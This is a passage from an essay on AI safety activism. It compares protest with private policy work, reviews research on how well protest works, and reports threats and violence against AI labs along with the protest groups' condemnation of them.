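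He also thought a movement would get stuck on outdated demands. Members commit to a specific demand and can feel betrayed when their leaders change it, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. His examples were a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a rule for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, both of which he considered unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners can point to death counts to justify moving from seat belts to speed limits, but leaders of an AI movement would find it harder to justify a new demand to members because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall.

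A demand for a pause until developers can show that their systems are safe avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't depend on a particular number of operations. It is also simple enough to put on a banner. But campaigners may never win such a large demand, while they could have won audits or better protection for whistleblowers.

PauseAI US has tried to guard against capture by other causes. Felix De Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, doubted that such an alliance would hold. He expected passionate people who understood the subject poorly to overwhelm it, and cited arguments over data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, replied that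 technical and policy experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects.

Leicht's next objection was that organised support can make genuine support look fake. He thought senators had voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition came from ordinary voters. If well-funded safety groups had spent the previous year building a movement, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition as the work of those groups. Politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 activists, he argued, but treat the activists as a sign of a wider mood unless someone paid to organise them.

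This objection becomes stronger as protest groups get more money, and the Future of Life Institute is already PauseAI's largest funder. But politicians can also consult opinion polls, which do not depend on who organised a march. One reader objected to Leicht's essay on principle, asking what right a small group in San Francisco had to decide who could know and talk about AI risk. That is a strong reply to anyone who wants to keep the public uninformed, but Leicht worried mainly about how to organise people. He suggested narrower groups like Encode, which speaks for young people and has worked on specific laws. Other such groups could represent artists or workers.

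### Quiet work in governments

Other sceptics of protest hoped to persuade officials privately. In 2026 a co-founder of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, estimated that 70% of its work consisted of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. In France a handful of people around the president and ministers make the important decisions on AI, and they know one another. An activist who arrives with an urgent speech may lose the only contact who matters. CeSIA preferred to help advisers with their current work, and to raise catastrophic risk once they trusted it. This approach had helped it get questions about whistleblower protection and intolerable risks into the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international agreement on AI.

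Policy work seeks influence from inside governments, so a person who has lost all trust in OpenAI can still do it. The controversies weakened the case for influencing companies privately but did little to weaken the case for advising a minister. That may help explain why so many people who were disillusioned with the labs turned to policy work rather than protest.

The co-founder admitted that such access can disappear at the next election, and that a trusted adviser may become a flatterer. A critic who works in the same French circles added that mistakes in invisible work go uncorrected. If an organisation gives a minister's office bad advice, nobody outside sees the mistake, and the office may stop listening to other safety groups as well.

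Soon afterwards the same writer made the case for much more advocacy. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), governments and companies already know of many useful safety measures and do not apply them, mostly because the people in charge do not believe in the danger. The essay sorts policymakers into four levels:

- Level 0: they know that serious people see a big problem.
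- Level 1: they are convinced that AI threatens human survival.
- Level 2: they actively push for measures against that threat.
- Level 3: they do so even at some political cost.

The writer counted 40 members of the US Congress, or about 7%, who had publicly discussed AGI or losing control of AI, and roughly three who had reached the highest level. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, one contained the word "takeover". In 2023, senior European Commission officials held 84 meetings about AI with industry and 12 with civil society groups. The writer disclosed running an organisation that does this kind of advocacy.

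These figures support more advocacy, but they do not show that protest is the right kind. The essay distinguishes between convincing policymakers of the danger and using public attention to pressure them to act. It says both matter but concentrates on the first, which requires repeated private conversations. Even these persuade people slowly. In the research it cites, ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps changed attitudes very little, by about 0.08 standard deviations.

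The writer also thought that the two approaches help each other. Press coverage of AI risk had made many officials easier to approach, but someone still had to talk to them. An outside campaign can persuade a minister that the subject is worth their time, and an adviser can then propose a measure. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further, arguing that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Neither essay measures the benefit, though, and the partnership fails if the campaign makes officials unwilling to meet the adviser.

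### What research on protest has found

In 2022 Social Change Lab reviewed the research on whether protest works and graded its conclusions by the strength of the evidence. It was most confident that protest movements can have important short-term effects in North America and Western Europe. It had medium confidence that they can shift votes by 2 to 5% and public opinion by up to 10%. It had low confidence that they can change policy or policymakers' beliefs, or that their effects on public opinion last, and a campaign for a pause needs all three.

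A commenter on *Protest movements*, an EA Forum post about the group's work, objected that the group had judged the strength of evidence by counting the studies that supported a conclusion. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of a useless tactic, about 50 would find a statistically significant effect by chance. The commenter also suspected that people answering the group's polls had said what they thought the pollsters wanted to hear.

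In *Do protests work?* (2025), Michael Dickens, an independent researcher who had donated to PauseAI US, looked for stronger evidence on that question. He set aside studies that only found a correlation between protests and public support, because support may cause protests rather than the reverse. He kept five studies that used the weather as a natural experiment. Rain keeps people at home, so if protest day is unexpectedly wet in one county and dry in another, the difference in protest turnout is close to random. Any later difference in how the two counties vote is then probably due to the protest.

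Researchers can test this method by repeating the analysis with rain on days without a protest. If that rain seems to affect votes just as much, something else is causing the result. The study of the 2009 protests by the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, used 627 such dates and largely passed. The study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed because rain a month before the protests seemed to matter almost as much, and Dickens left that study out of his average.

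| Protests | Estimated effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | Republican vote share up 1.55 points | Neighbouring counties share the same weather, so the result may look slightly too certain |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of women candidates up 2.48 points | Rain alone did not predict attendance, so the researchers used a mix of weather measures |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | Favourable views of the cause up 0.90 points | The uncertainty is large compared with the effect |
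| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share up 2.7 points | Rain before the protests gave similar results |
| Violent protests of the 1960s | Democratic vote share among white voters down 5.56 points | A single study |

Dickens combined the Tea Party, Women's March and Earth Day results and found an average gain of 1.59 percentage points. He calculated that if three equally precise studies had found no effect and gone unpublished, including them would lower the average to 0.80 points and make the evidence much weaker. He was still 90% confident that protest works in some settings. He disclosed that he would prefer protest to work, but he also published his calculations and rejected a favourable study, which makes his conclusion more credible.

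### How far the evidence applies to AI

The weather studies covered huge nationwide protests in the United States about causes that millions of people already supported. In the Women's March study, an extra 1% of the population on the streets raised women's vote share by about 12.7 points. PauseAI's largest protest drew 300 people in London, roughly 0.003% of the city's population of about nine million. At the same rate, they would shift a vote by 0.04 points. The figure is only illustrative, because the studies do not cover such small events, but a small protest clearly has to work in some other way, for instance by attracting journalists or embarrassing a company.

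Animal advocacy protests are closer in scale to AI protests, and the research on them is less encouraging. Faunalytics' *Protest Movements* mentions a study in which protests reduced people's pro-animal behaviour, and notes that very large movements such as Extinction Rebellion are exceptions. One defender of PauseAI's approach replied to such doubts that every large protest movement began with small protests. That is true, but many other movements stayed small, and people rarely study them.

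What protesters demand also matters. *The impact of protest on animal advocacy* advises groups to choose goals that the public already half accepts and that a particular company or official could grant, and it describes "go vegan" as unlikely to achieve much. Asking a lab to shut down its main business resembles "go vegan", while asking Google to publish a safety report is closer to what the paper recommends.

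Another difference is how much time campaigners have. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which quickly changed public opinion. But Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807, twenty years after the campaigners founded their committee, and abolishing slavery completely took about three more decades. Someone who expects AGI within ten years cannot wait that long, though the same objection would apply to most laws and treaties.

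### When militants help or harm moderates

Even an unpopular protest can help a cause through the radical flank effect, which is how a movement's militants affect its moderates. The effect is positive if the militants draw attention to the problem and make the moderates look reasonable, and negative if the public blames the moderates for what the militants do.

The best-known recent evidence comes from Britain, where researchers polled the public just before and just after a wave of disruptive protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil in 2022. According to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. The fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in the result. The researchers also had no similar country without protests to compare with, so other news that month could explain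 some of the change. Rogers gave a second example, Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked them, but home insulation became a much more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy.

Three experiments on American causes found that tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support for the cause itself, because people identified less with the movement. This can be consistent with the British polls, which measured support for a moderate group rather than for the cause. Friends of the Earth could gain support by looking sensible beside Just Stop Oil even while some people became less supportive of climate action. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens called the evidence on disruptive protest ambiguous and said it had made him more confident in his doubts about Stop AI.

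For AI, the main question is whether the public can tell the groups apart. In *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate …*, a summary of its Just Stop Oil polling, Social Change Lab warns that the benefit may be greatest in large movements with clearly separate factions. Leicht thought AI safety was very unlikely to pass this test. Only a small expert audience knows the arguments in detail, so he expected protests to shape what everyone else thinks of the field, and he thought funding would probably link the movement to policy groups. A casual news reader could also easily mistake PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI for one group because their names are similar.

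### The threat to OpenAI and later violence

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. A message to employees said that a person from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" (WIRED report, shared in Jacobine, 2025, *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*). The person was Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's co-founders. Techdirt reports that he may also have tried to get weapons, although OpenAI's security team saw no sign of an active threat at the time.

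Early that morning Kirchner had announced that he was no longer part of the group. By Goldman's account, he had allegedly assaulted another of its leaders during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. People who called the police that day said he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. One advocate of reducing AI risk, who wrote *You can't trust violence*, had phoned AI companies to warn their security teams about him.

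Nobody was hurt at OpenAI, but the episode was close to what critics of protest had feared. Stop AI had a firm rule against violence, but it could not control what one of its founders allegedly said or did after leaving.

A more serious attack followed on 10 April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan with attempted murder and attempted arson, and Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, report that police found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI chief executives and investors. He pleaded not guilty. His known links to the protest groups were thin:

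- He had posted 34 messages over two years on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence.
- He had asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he received a firm yes and stopped posting.

He had never been a member of either group, and both condemned the firebombing, but it still harmed them. When Elmore landed in Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, people were asking her about the attack. Some Stop AI members became anxious about being associated with it.

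Observers disagreed about who was responsible. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. He thought ignoring the peaceful groups could make violence more likely, and said the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody addressed their complaints. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argued that non-violent protest gives people "something other than violence to do".

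Two incidents are too few to show whether protest groups encourage violence or prevent it. Avoiding protest would not remove the frightening message, because senior lab employees and scientists also say that AI might kill everyone. The case against violence is much clearer. *You can't trust violence* argues that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and push AI further into the hands of security agencies, which would make public oversight and international agreements harder. It acknowledges that the best-known research supporting non-violence concerns campaigns for independence or regime change, not a change in one policy. The study of the 1960s protests is a closer match and also found that violence backfired.

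Ellis and colleagues found that San Francisco police had later responded to several more threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that protesters had wrecked an AI lab and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. That month, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) described an effort by the company to monitor its opponents. If labs respond to violence by watching activists in general, peaceful campaigners will be harmed too.

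Civil disobedience belongs in a different category, though opponents may not treat it that way. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls Wynd Kaufmyn, a Stop AI organiser who locked OpenAI's doors, the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest. Supporters of such tactics often cite the suffragettes and the American civil rights movement. In *mhr's quick takes*, the EA Forum user mhr replied that the clearest successes came from people who broke the laws that excluded them from politics. mhr found it much harder to name a case where activists who could already vote clearly advanced a good cause by damaging property. That point applies more to sabotage than to Kaufmyn's protest, since locking a door damages little.

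It is unclear whether any of this reduced support for AI safety. Krištopaitytė reported that 52% of Americans were worried about AI five months after the attack on Altman's home, so the violence evidently did not end that worry. But people can fear AI and also dislike the groups that campaign against it. Only a poll that asked about those groups before and after the attack could show whether their reputation suffered.

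### What someone who distrusts the labs can still do

Legal and policy pressure suits people who accept Leicht's objections. It depends little on the general public, and a single militant is less likely to discredit a lawsuit than a march. But it requires a law that covers the problem and an official with the power to act. The attorneys general had both when OpenAI tried to remove its non-profit's control. A governor can also veto a bill, and companies can outspend its supporters, as happened to the SB 1047 campaign.

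Protest makes more sense to people who, like Dickens, think officials will not act until voters demand it. He preferred political advocacy in principle but found it hard to judge from outside, and he had become wary of the field's insiders, a large minority of whom he thought were predictably making things worse. He valued PauseAI US for being open about what it wanted and for its campaigns to get people to write to Congress, which may matter more than its demonstrations. He was less sure about small protests than large ones, and in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* he noted that the group's protests had produced no big visible effects in the past year.

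Selective cooperation means helping a lab only in ways that remain useful if its leaders turn out to be untrustworthy. Conor Barnes applied this rule when he kept security jobs at OpenAI on the 80,000 Hours job board and dropped most others. Another version is to stay at a lab and speak out, as *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) urged. Cooperation of this kind is hard to combine with protest because a researcher who pickets a company may find it harder to get access to its models, so different people often do the two.

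Someone who loses trust in the labs can also leave the field instead of protesting. Jacob Coxon quit both Anthropic and the AI industry, and others may have left without announcing it. Dickens put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% and wrote that no plan looked feasible to him, including a pause, more moderate regulation and technical research. He still supported the campaign for a pause because he thought it was the least bad plan he knew of. Someone who agreed with him about everything except the value of protest could reasonably leave AI safety to work on a different problem.
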